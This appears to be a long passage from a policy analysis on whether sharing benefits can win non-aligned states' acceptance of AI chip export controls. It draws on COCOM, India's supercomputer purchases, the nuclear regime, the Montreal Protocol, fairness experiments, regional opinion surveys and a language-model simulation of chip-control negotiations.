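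Staying outside COCOM had disadvantages as well as advantages. Each neutral negotiated with Washington alone and had to keep proving that it could be trusted, whereas small members such as Denmark could join others in blocking American proposals. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead. But the neutrals, which had restricted strategic goods, kept much of their other trade with socialist Europe. They supplied about half of all non-communist exports to the region during the Korean War, and still close to 40% at the end of the 1950s.

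Full compliance with the COCOM embargo would have been expensive for Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union and sold between a fifth and a quarter of its exports to communist countries. Finnish officials helped to stop the re-export of Western goods but refused to halt sales of Finnish tankers and copper. COCOM members tolerated this, partly because harsh treatment might have strengthened the Finnish communists, and in 1954 and 1958 they took many of the Finnish products off the embargo lists.

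### Easier licences for states with similar controls

By the 1980s, newly industrialising countries could make or resell many controlled goods, and the United States began to offer a more regular arrangement than private deals. In July 1985 the U.S. Congress amended section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act. Under the amendment, if a state outside COCOM agreed to export restrictions "comparable in practice" to COCOM's, the Secretary of Commerce had to treat exports to it like exports to a member.

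The National Academies list five things that COCOM wanted from such a state:

- import certificates and proof of delivery;
- control over re-exports of COCOM members' goods;
- control over its own exports of the same kinds of goods;
- cooperation with checks before licensing and after shipment;
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

The United States rewarded countries with less paperwork, in steps, as they put their controls into practice. Under a general licence, for example, an American exporter could ship to them without applying each time.

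| Country | First benefit | Benefits by December 1990, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |

The number of benefits overstates what the scheme offered. The National Academies considered only a few of them to be of significant value, and Sweden and Singapore had received none of those. The most generous, a licence for nearly all trade among COCOM members, was still in draft, and no country outside COCOM was eligible for it. A Reagan administration paper in the Reagan Library describes the 1985 provision as a way to extend the decontrol of low-technology goods. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the country was still waiting for its first benefits in 1990.

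The timing also makes it doubtful that the licences produced the controls. According to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*, based on interviews in early 1986, Austria had adopted a new control policy at the end of 1984, before Congress amended the law. Sweden had issued end-use certificates for sensitive American computers since 1982, and publicity about diverted machines had changed attitudes there. These governments may have hoped for better treatment, and they were under American pressure. But the formal benefits came later, so they could at most have helped maintain or tighten the controls.

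Austria's government considered it politically impossible for a neutral state to adopt COCOM's lists, so it enforced whatever conditions the country of origin had attached to a shipment. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* explains that Austrian-made goods remained free of such limits except to prevent shortages or price swings. A state that doesn't want to join an embargo on China could use a similar method for chips, enforcing the terms on which it imported them.

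The scheme also had the baseline problem that Dennis and colleagues describe, because the United States was mostly offering to relax its own restrictions. Other COCOM members rarely restricted sales to friendly countries, so they had little to relax. The National Academies found no COCOM-wide economic benefits for states that cooperated and no real penalty for those that did not. A government that wanted Western machine tools could often buy them outside the United States without the American paperwork.

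Companies were trying to avoid that paperwork. Swedish firms told the 1986 panel that they complied with American re-export rules but wanted to design products without American components. One British company was using a computer to list its American parts so that it could find other suppliers for them. French industrialists made similar remarks four years later, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991), though the director of a German industry federation said few German firms had deliberately avoided American parts. These comments came from unofficial meetings, and nobody counted how many firms switched, but they fit the pattern the National Academies describe. Other countries accepted American re-export controls when the United States was the only source of many advanced products and they depended on it for aid and protection. The rules became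 harder to impose as more countries became able to supply such products.

In late 1993, about two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, the members of COCOM agreed to end it, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took effect in 1996 with 33 members and let each apply the common list at its own discretion.

### India's supercomputer

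President Reagan promised in 1985 to sell India advanced technology, and India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The United States offered one, subject to safeguards. Such machines could also help to design nuclear weapons, and American officials feared that the technology might reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. The $15 million sale would be the first of such sensitive technology to a non-Western country. An American letter to India's prime minister, held by the National Security Archive, confirms that the sale depended on the safeguards.

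India got a smaller American computer than it had asked for. In November 1987 a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, asked why the country was settling for an inferior machine (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The minister of state for external affairs replied that the Americans would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the higher-capacity X-MP/24, and that the smaller model used identical processors and met India's needs.

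The safeguards lasted for years, and the Cray at India's weather-forecasting centre remained under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The United States had also barred its use in space and nuclear research. A recollection from the Indian space programme, in Geospatial World, describes an American-appointed gatekeeper who watched who came in and what they processed. The programme effectively could not use the Cray for its radar images, although the programme's own computer needed 12 to 18 hours to process one airborne scene. The safeguards seem to have kept forbidden users away, but those users included some of the best-equipped scientists in the country, who then had good reason to want an Indian machine.

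India built several supercomputers of its own. The National Aeronautical Laboratory's Flosolver dates from 1986, when talks on buying an American Cray were still deadlocked. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which completed its PARAM 8000 in 1991. The nuclear and defence laboratories also built their own machines. American restrictions probably sped up this work, but they weren't its only cause, since India had wanted technological independence long before. The machines still used foreign parts, and the PARAM 8000 joined many transputers, small processors that a British company sold commercially. A country that can't buy advanced AI chips has no equally simple workaround, because the rules restrict the processors themselves.

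Cray built India a second supercomputer, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but never delivered it. The deal collapsed in December 1992 after a two-year dispute over safeguards. By March 1993 the company was using the machine's insides to test replacement parts, according to a Stuart Auerbach story reprinted in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021).

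In January 1993, five days before leaving office, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer to China over objections from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton*. China said it would use the machine for weather forecasts, as India had. A Pentagon official had told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that his department opposed sales to countries that spread weapons. China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and India had not, so the United States could claim that the cases differed, but India would have found it hard to see a consistent rule.

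India later gained most of its access to powerful computers once technical progress had made them ordinary, rather than through diplomacy. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* found that IBM installed a supercomputer at the same institute in Bangalore in 1994 and had raised its speed from 1.4 to 5.8 billion operations a second by June 1997. On published figures, even the original version was about twice as fast as the Cray that Bush had approved for China. Washington also raised its thresholds. After one change, computers below 7,000 million theoretical operations a second no longer counted as supercomputers or needed a security plan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. From December 1999, the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed some computers to go to India without individual licences.

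### The nuclear bargain and its critics

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, offered a similar exchange to all states. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept international inspections. In return, the states that had them promised to work towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided that the use conforms with the treaty's ban on weapons. It also commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Because it specifies no sum of money, technology or deadline, a member can claim that suppliers owe it cooperation, but not that any supplier must sell it a particular reactor.

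The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already existed when the treaty was signed, promotes nuclear energy and inspects facilities. Its board has 35 seats. Thirteen go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 for two-year terms (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). States outside the leading group therefore have a say in the inspections, which non-members of COCOM never had. Wasil and colleagues conclude that security agreements use shared benefits to encourage participation. Their cases show that such benefits are common, but not that any state joined because of them.

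Many states had reasons to sign besides access to peaceful technology. Some had an ally's nuclear protection, some had never wanted a bomb, and most gained if their neighbours promised not to build one. In 1991 the National Academies counted more than 140 signatories. The states of concern that had not signed were Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Iran, Iraq and North Korea had signed but were also of concern. The offer of peaceful technology had not persuaded several of the states whose restraint mattered most, and signing did not remove concern about a state's intentions.

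India's nuclear test in 1974 led to a long dispute over Article IV. India had made the plutonium for the test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters began to meet in London as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1978 they published common guidelines that covered technology as well as equipment. The exporters promised restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, even to treaty members that accepted inspections.

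Many developing countries saw this as a second set of rules that exporters had written in private. These countries had given up nuclear weapons in return for access without discrimination, and now a small group was deciding which parts of the technology they could have. The Non-Aligned Movement has repeatedly objected at the treaty's review conferences. The complaint is about both distribution, since some states keep plants that others can't buy, and procedure, since the buyers had no vote. The suppliers reply that Article IV doesn't oblige anyone to make a particular sale, and that a country with an enrichment plant could leave the treaty and make weapons quickly. Both points are reasonable readings of the text.

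Even so, most of them stayed in the treaty. A state can resent how suppliers apply a bargain and still prefer it to having neighbours with no such obligations.

### Whether civilian aid spread weapons programmes

Access can also defeat the purpose of the controls. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this for nuclear technology using more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as military threats, he found that states that received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Every country that began a weapons programme after 1955 had first received some civilian assistance.

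The proposed mechanism is that civilian nuclear projects train engineers and provide materials and know-how, which makes a weapons programme cheaper, more likely to succeed, and so more tempting to a leader who later feels threatened. The main difficulty is that a government already thinking about weapons has a reason to seek civilian help. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because secret intentions are not in the data. A great many countries also had civilian nuclear agreements after 1955, which makes it less striking that all the new weapons programmes began in countries that had them.

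Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied assistance from the IAEA itself, which is much closer to the benefit that Article IV promises. They separated projects by subject and found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing and processing nuclear fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. This is physically plausible because enrichment and reprocessing can yield bomb material, unlike equipment for a cancer clinic. Selection is a problem here too, because states choose which projects to request.

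The findings in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) are more reassuring. States with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes add technical capacity, but they also attract foreign intelligence attention and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because it has more to lose. Fuhrmann instead measured cooperation agreements, and a country can sign many of these without ever running a power reactor. Together the studies suggest that the kind of help matters more than the amount, and that dependence on a supplier can restrain a recipient. None of them shows that the offer of help persuaded states to accept the controls.

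### Exemptions and withdrawals

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its export terms. Any state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state now had to put all its nuclear facilities under inspection before it could buy the members' main nuclear exports. India, which had never signed the treaty, could not comply without opening its weapons programme to inspectors. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to resolve this, and on 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement.

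In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, align its export controls with the suppliers' guidelines and refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology. This is the closest nuclear precedent for sharing benefits in exchange for acceptance of export controls, because a leading non-aligned state adopted the suppliers' controls as part of a deal for access.

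The deal didn't cause all of this. India's parliament had passed a law against transfers of weapons technology shortly before the July announcement, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution already required every state to have such controls. India also had its own reasons to keep nuclear technology from Pakistan and others. The new inspections are easier to attribute to the exemption, since India had refused them for decades. They excluded the military reactors, which made them easier for India to accept. The deal let India import uranium from several countries, but by 2020 no American company had built a reactor there, partly because of an Indian law on liability for accidents.

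Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last suppliers to agree to the exemption, which gave a state outside the treaty access that members had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons. Pakistan wanted similar treatment and didn't get it. China then agreed to supply two more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them, although several other suppliers disagreed. The exemption brought one important state closer to the controls, but it also gave China, a rival supplier, an argument for loosening them. In the tariff model of Becko and colleagues, the best terms similarly go to the states that are most reluctant to align, and the nuclear case shows that states that complied from the start can be slow to accept such terms.

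Iran's experience shows the effect of withdrawing benefits. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran at first kept to the limits, as the IAEA verified, and then reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. Its government had complied largely for the benefits. American critics had argued that the agreement was too weak, but the withdrawal still gives other states reason to doubt how long a supplier's promise will last, because it came while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

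### Money and trade limits in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most likely case in which offering benefits persuaded states to accept controls. Its members agreed to cut production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans.

Barrett attributes the treaty's success to its restrictions on trade with non-members, which are set out in Article 4. Starting in January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members. An amendment also required them to ban exports of those chemicals to non-members from January 1993. Members also restricted imports of some products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these limits if it showed that it was following the same phase-out rules. The penalty therefore depended on how a country controlled the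 chemicals, much as section 5(k) rewarded controls that were comparable in practice.

Developing countries with low consumption also received a ten-year delay. China and India still stayed out. Both had large populations with few refrigerators, and they argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the more expensive substitutes. If they had expanded their use of CFCs, they could have undone much of what the members achieved.

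In London in 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of compliance in developing countries. They set it at $160 million for 1991–93, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The additional $80 million was only about four cents per person for their combined population of two billion, so the expectation of later payments must also have mattered. The fund's budget for 2024–26 is $965 million, and total contributions since 1991 exceed $4 billion.

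The timing suggests that the money mattered. The threat of trade limits had existed since 1987, but China and India did not join until the fund was agreed. By then, however, the import ban had begun and the export ban was approaching, so staying out was becoming harder. The scientific evidence of damage had also grown stronger, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The fund was probably necessary for China and India to join when they did, but it is impossible to say whether it would have been enough without the trade limits.

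Its design also dealt with two complaints that recur in the other cases. Developing and industrialised countries have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a vote needs a majority of both groups. The 1990 amendment also recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. If these fail to arrive, a country can give notice, and the other members can't start proceedings against it while they consider the matter. This gives recipients some protection if the benefits stop, which India did not have for its second Cray.

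### What carries over to chips

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent and probably the least similar. Every country benefits from a thicker ozone layer, so the fund had to cover only the part of a poor country's phase-out costs that exceeded its own benefit. Many non-aligned states have no comparable interest in slowing Chinese AI. COCOM had the same basic purpose as the chip controls, denying a rival military advantage, and in that case the United States relied heavily on threats. The nuclear treaty falls between the two, since many members want their neighbours to remain without weapons.

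Even COCOM had an easier task in some respects than the chip controls do. Swiss trade with the Soviet bloc was small, and most of the neutrals feared Moscow more than Washington. China is a leading trading partner for most non-aligned states, and many of them don't see it as a threat. Finland had a large eastern trade and a powerful neighbour, so it is a better comparison for Malaysia or Indonesia than Switzerland is. Finland enforced conditions on other countries' goods but refused to restrict its own. The nuclear suppliers had another advantage because the Soviet Union, the state best able to undercut the Western suppliers, belonged to their group and helped write the rules. China, by contrast, is both the target of the chip controls and the main alternative supplier.

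AI chips lose their value faster than nuclear technology, which affects both suppliers and recipients. A nuclear reactor can run for decades, and knowledge of enrichment stays useful, so a mistaken nuclear transfer has lasting effects. An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, so a shipment is less risky for the supplier, but a slow offer may be worth little to the recipient, as the Indian Institute of Science discovered. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes to make chip access conditional on inspections, acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to build. If an AI regime took as long, several generations of chips would become obsolete before it was finished.

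AI chips are difficult to share safely because they have so many uses. Nuclear suppliers can help with medical isotopes while withholding enrichment equipment, but a customer can use the same AI chips to serve a hospital, train a frontier model or run a military programme, much as a Cray supercomputer could forecast the monsoon or simulate a warhead. The supplier therefore has to monitor how the chips are used, and the Indian gatekeeper shows how intrusive that can be. Software might do this less visibly, but a government may object just as strongly to foreign monitoring of its data centres.

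Private ownership of the technology also matters. The ozone fund used governments' money to cover costs that poor countries would otherwise have had to finance themselves. Nvidia wants to sell its chips, and its customers usually pay full price, so an American licence may not look like a gift. A subsidy, a guaranteed delivery date or free training would be easier to recognise as a gift.

Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air, unlike the transfer of a server from one owner to another. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had unexpectedly risen, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China without needing permission to inspect factories.

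## Surveys and experiments on fairness in international bargains

The ozone fund gave developing countries both money and half the seats on its committee, so its history can't show which mattered more to China and India. In an experiment, researchers can change how fair an offer is while keeping its value the same. But participants usually bargain over small sums or judge an imaginary treaty, which is very different from a government deciding whether to inspect shipments of servers.

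### Refusing unequal offers

The standard experiment is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a fixed sum, such as $10, and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1. *Fair Play?* (2020), a paper on American attitudes to trade, treats it as well established that people will give up money if they feel the split is unequal. Fehr and Charness (2024) reviewed evidence from laboratories and workplaces and concluded that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind and only a minority are purely selfish.

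Fairness therefore has an effect beyond material gain, at least for individuals who play once. A government's refusal is harder to interpret. A state that turns down a poor offer this year may get a better one next year, so even a wholly selfish government might refuse.

UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* describes an ultimatum game whose players included former members of the U.S. House of Representatives, senior government officials and corporate strategists. These decision-makers cared more about fairness than the general population did, and according to UC San Diego, their concern grew with experience. Because the players came largely from American institutions, the result is better evidence about the people who would make the coalition's offers than about those who would receive them.

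*Fair is Fair* (Kertzer and Rathbun, 2015) brought this line of research into international relations, combining a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival work on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. Kertzer and Rathbun measured how much weight each participant gave to other people's outcomes, then tested whether this explained how much participants offered, whether offers were accepted and whether negotiations failed. Participants who gave more weight to others, called prosocial in the paper, were less likely to exploit a strong position. On this account, the effect of fairness depends on who is negotiating, so a new trade minister could change a state's response to the same terms. But the researchers could not assign people a sense of fairness at random, so something else about prosocial people may explain part of the difference.

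Weak bargaining positions matter most for the chip controls, because many states have few other suppliers. *Do individuals care about fairness in burden sharing for climate change mitigation?* used an ultimatum game in which unequal players divided the cost of preventing climate change. Richer players paid more. But when one player was more vulnerable, proposers suggested divisions that were worse for that player. Vulnerable responders still rejected many of the unfair offers. A coalition that relies on a state's lack of alternatives could likewise offer unfair terms that the state rejects, even though doing so hurts it.

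### How much a fair rule is worth

Ultimatum games show that fairness matters, but they don't show how it compares with cost when people judge an international agreement. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, measured the effects of both. They surveyed representative samples of 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom and 2,500 in the United States. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each. The researchers randomly varied every feature, including the cost to an average household, the rule for dividing costs between countries, the number of members, the monitoring body and the penalty for missing targets. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately.

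| Feature of the agreement | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1% of GDP | Costs 0.5% of GDP | −10 |
| Costs 2% of GDP | Costs 0.5% of GDP | about −25 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions | Only rich countries pay | +5 to +7 |
| 80 countries take part | 20 countries take part | +9 |
| 160 countries take part | 20 countries take part | +15 |
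| Medium penalty | No penalty | −2 |
| High penalty | No penalty | −5 |

Cost had the largest effect on which agreement people chose, but the rule for sharing it also mattered. Household cost varied independently of the rule, so the preference for certain rules was not simply a preference for lower cost. On these estimates, a preferred rule made up for an extra cost of about 0.25 to 0.4% of GDP, or very roughly $30 to $40 a month for an American household. A moderate increase in cost would therefore cancel the rule's advantage.

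The effect of membership is less clearly about fairness, because an agreement with more members is also likely to cut more emissions. Bechtel and Scheve tried to separate the two explanations. Having 160 members rather than 20 raised the chance of choosing an agreement by 20 percentage points among people who strongly supported climate cooperation and by about 9 among those who didn't, which suggests that people cared about results. The respondents had also played a game with gift cards, and those who gave more when the other player did were almost twice as sensitive to the number of members. A government asked to close its ports to diverted chips while its neighbour's stay open could object on both grounds, since its effort would achieve little and the neighbour would take the trade.

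All four countries were rich democracies, and the least popular rule was the one that exempted poor countries. People in poor countries might well consider that rule the fairest. *A fair share* (2013) was a choice experiment in which people in the United States and China compared four ways of dividing the cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Overall, they favoured the rule that was cheapest for their own country. Americans preferred to divide costs by current emissions, and Chinese respondents by historical emissions.

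This result complicates any plan to win acceptance through fair terms. Both sides of a negotiation may care about fairness and still get no closer to agreement, because each can sincerely hold the principle that suits it. An American official might think it fair to allot chips according to how well a state enforces the controls. An Indonesian official might prefer to allot them by population, or might argue that a state which did nothing to cause the rivalry shouldn't have to suffer for it. Offering more chips could narrow this disagreement, but repeating that the existing formula is fair would not.

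People's interests and values both help to explain their support for climate cooperation. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, found that people employed in polluting industries were 7 percentage points less likely to support it, while reciprocal and altruistic people were about 10 points more supportive. These findings compare different kinds of people, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the results from the randomised agreements.

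Whether benefit-sharing lasts also depends partly on the public in the donor country. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports a similar experiment from April 2021, in which 1,751 American adults chose between plans to vaccinate the world. Raising the cost from $1 to $5 per household reduced support by 7 points, and raising it to $20 reduced support by 18. Even $20 from every household would have raised only about $2.4 billion of the estimated $50 billion needed. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The vaccine experiment suggests that Americans' support for addressing that gap would fall quickly if they had to pay. Licensing exports of chips that customers buy at full price does not require American households to pay, which may help to explain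 its appeal in Washington.

### Consultation compared with a larger share

The climate experiments mostly concern distributive fairness. The strongest evidence for procedural fairness comes from actual negotiations. *Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) compared 22 trade negotiations, 12 bilateral and ten multilateral. Procedural justice here covers fair representation, a fair hearing, freedom from coercion and openness. Distributive justice covers equality, proportionality, need and compensation.

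Procedural justice correlated very strongly with the agreements' effectiveness, and significantly more strongly than distributive justice did. Distributive justice made a difference only where the parties had also respected procedural principles. If the same held for chips, a generous allotment would achieve little with a government that had no chance to discuss the conditions.

Albin and Druckman found a different pattern in 20 environmental negotiations. In the ten large multilateral cases, procedural justice had a correlation of 0.81 with effectiveness. In the ten bilateral or small-group cases, the correlation was −0.67 after they controlled for distributive justice, so fairer procedures went with less effective agreements. Distributive justice was also linked to effectiveness, whether or not the procedure was fair. With ten cases in each group, one or two unusual negotiations could change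 the figures considerably. States have mostly negotiated access to chips with Washington one at a time, and the trade and environmental results for bilateral talks conflict.

Neither comparison shows that fair procedures caused the better agreements. Parties that already trust each other may find it easier both to consult and to agree. For the environmental cases, coders scored the procedures mainly from books and articles, whose writers knew how the talks had ended and may have described successful ones more favourably. "Effectiveness" here covers only how many issues the parties settled, how long they took and how broad the agreement was. It does not cover whether they kept to the agreement afterwards, which is what matters most for export controls.

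In a review of research on justice in negotiation, Druckman and Wagner report that peace agreements lasted longer when the negotiators had followed principles of equality in the outcome. This may mean that fair procedures help parties reach an agreement and fair distribution helps keep it in force, although a peace agreement is a very different bargain from a chip licence.

A coalition would give up less by making its procedures fairer than by distributing benefits more fairly. It could publish draft rules, hear objections before the rules take effect and treat similar states alike without giving up any chips. The evidence that this would help is encouraging for talks among many states but mixed for talks between two.

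### Opinion in the states concerned

The most detailed recent survey covers Southeast Asia, where much of the trade in diverted and rented compute has taken place. For *The State of Southeast Asia*, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,008 people online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. They sought out informed people in business, government, research, civil society and international organisations, so the results reflect a kind of elite opinion and have no ordinary margin of error. In one question, they asked which side the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) should choose if forced to align with either China or the United States.

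| Respondents from | Chose China in 2025 (%) | Chose China in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Malaysia | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Singapore | 47.1 | 66.3 |
| Thailand | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Vietnam | 26.5 | 40.8 |
| Philippines | 13.6 | 23.2 |
| ASEAN average | 47.7 | 52.0 |

China had also led in 2024, with 50.5%, according to Malay Mail (2026), so the regional majority has changed sides twice in two years. Asialink's *When US leadership loses its sheen* warns against treating the latest result as a regional turn towards Beijing. The country figures support this caution, since six of the eleven countries moved slightly towards the United States. China's average share rose because of large shifts towards it in Singapore, Vietnam, the Philippines and Indonesia, and because the average included Timor-Leste for the first time. Every country has equal weight in the average, so the 67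 respondents from Timor-Leste count as much as the 236 from Indonesia. Without Timor-Leste, China's share would be 51.4%.

The first four rows matter more for chip controls than the average does, because those countries are leading importers of advanced chips. Most respondents in all four chose China.

Respondents chose a side only because the question left them no other option. When Lin and colleagues asked how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry between the two powers, 55.2% wanted it to strengthen its own unity and resilience, 24.1% wanted it to keep avoiding sides, and 14.4% wanted it to look for other partners. Only 6.3% thought it had to choose between the two. Most respondents therefore prefer some form of non-alignment, which would conflict with a request to join a bloc but perhaps not with a request to inspect cargo.

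Some follow-up questions bear on procedure. Among respondents who expected relations with the United States to worsen, 38.5% advised Washington to respect international law and institutions, the most common answer. Among those who expected relations with China to worsen, the largest group (35.1%) wanted Beijing to settle territorial disputes under international law, while 25.5% wanted it to respect their country's sovereignty and 20.1% wanted more balanced trade. Complaints about conduct therefore outnumbered complaints about economic shares. But only 289 people answered the question about China, and the disputes they had in mind were often maritime.

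Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* deals more directly with AI. It covers 25 countries, and the researchers interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

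Several non-aligned countries differed from the median. At least six in ten adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States on AI, as did at least half in Indonesia and South Africa. In Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, more people trusted China than distrusted it. Many people must therefore have trusted both powers, which looks like hedging by the public. People also tended to trust their own governments to regulate AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, a median of 55% did so, compared with 89% in India. Indians who trust the United States on AI may still want their own government to decide what happens in Indian data centres.

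Trust in the United States on AI may have fallen since, because it is linked to general opinion of the country, which worsened in 2025. In every other country surveyed, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it on AI. In Türkiye, 57% of those with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 12% of the rest. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) draws on more recent interviews, held in about three dozen countries between February and May 2026.

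The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the London consultancy Public First. Clear majorities in 11 of the countries thought that China had overtaken the United States in AI capability, but China was not the most trusted. A public that believes China is ahead will overestimate the outside option in the participation condition, whatever Huawei can actually deliver.

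All these questions concern general alignment, regulation or reputation. A respondent in Jakarta who would side with China if forced to choose might still support customs checks on American servers, particularly if the checks allowed imports to continue.

### Language models in the place of governments

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debate about the chip controls themselves. Language models played 13 actors affected by the American controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI developers on both sides, the European Union, Taiwan and India. The researchers gave each actor a record of its past conduct, along with its objectives, red lines and attitude to AI.

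The actors tried to persuade one another for ten rounds. When DeepSeek-V3 played the actors, 1 of 370 moves changed an actor's stance, compared with 13 of 390 when Qwen2.5-72B played them. The American political actors wanted to expand the controls. India, the European Union and companies on both sides wanted to adjust the thresholds, but this shared preference did not lead to joint action between the two sides. When the actors could propose joint projects, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. India and the other actors in between joined the Western side.

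Le and colleagues then told each actor to include a rival, and 37 of 72 coalitions included rivals. The resulting deals included a class of less powerful chips that both sides could verify, and an exchange of compute for safety commitments. None involved trading the most advanced chips.

The simulation is weak evidence that persuasion is useless and that states will side with their bloc unless somebody organises a deal. An actor that starts with fixed red lines will probably be hard to persuade, and one added instruction raised the share of cross-bloc coalitions from zero to about half. Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to that instruction. The training data for both models also ran to about 2024, so the models may have reproduced governments' known responses to the 2022 controls rather than predicting them independently.

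The benchmark's other results give little reason to trust the conversations. When models judged whether AI policies would help or harm particular actors, a single model considering all the actors together scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Separate models scored 0.65, and reached only 0.70 after three rounds of communication.

Another limitation, which Le and colleagues acknowledge, is that the public record leaves out private negotiation. Such a record would have missed Sweden's secret compliance with the Western embargo, for example. A language model also doesn't face elections, an understaffed customs service or lobbying by telecoms companies. India was the only clearly non-aligned state in the exercise, and the researchers didn't vary the benefits offered to it, so the simulation can't show whether a better offer would have changed its position.

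### From opinion to policy

Even good evidence about people is only indirect evidence about states. In early 2026, for example, 68% of the Malaysians in the Southeast Asian survey preferred China in the forced choice, but in November the government announced its disclosure rule for data centres, which is closer to what Washington wanted. A prediction of Malaysian policy based on the survey would probably have been wrong, because a government can share its elite's view of the great powers and still protect its supply of chips.

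Public opinion can still influence governments whose leaders need public approval. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, argue that such leaders don't simply seek the largest possible share, because the public also judges whether a settlement is fair. They conclude that ideas of fairness and how leaders frame a dispute may matter at least as much as material factors in explaining why some disputes end in war. Leaders could therefore act on the public's sense of unfairness even if they don't share it, or stir it up themselves.

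Public views about fairness can affect state policy only if the public is paying attention. Few voters will hear about a licence condition for a data centre, so ministries and companies can settle it between themselves. If a foreign government cut off an AI service that millions of people used, many more would notice, and a leader would find it much harder to accept the terms quietly. Fairness probably affects state policy more when the issue is more visible, and survey averages hide this difference.

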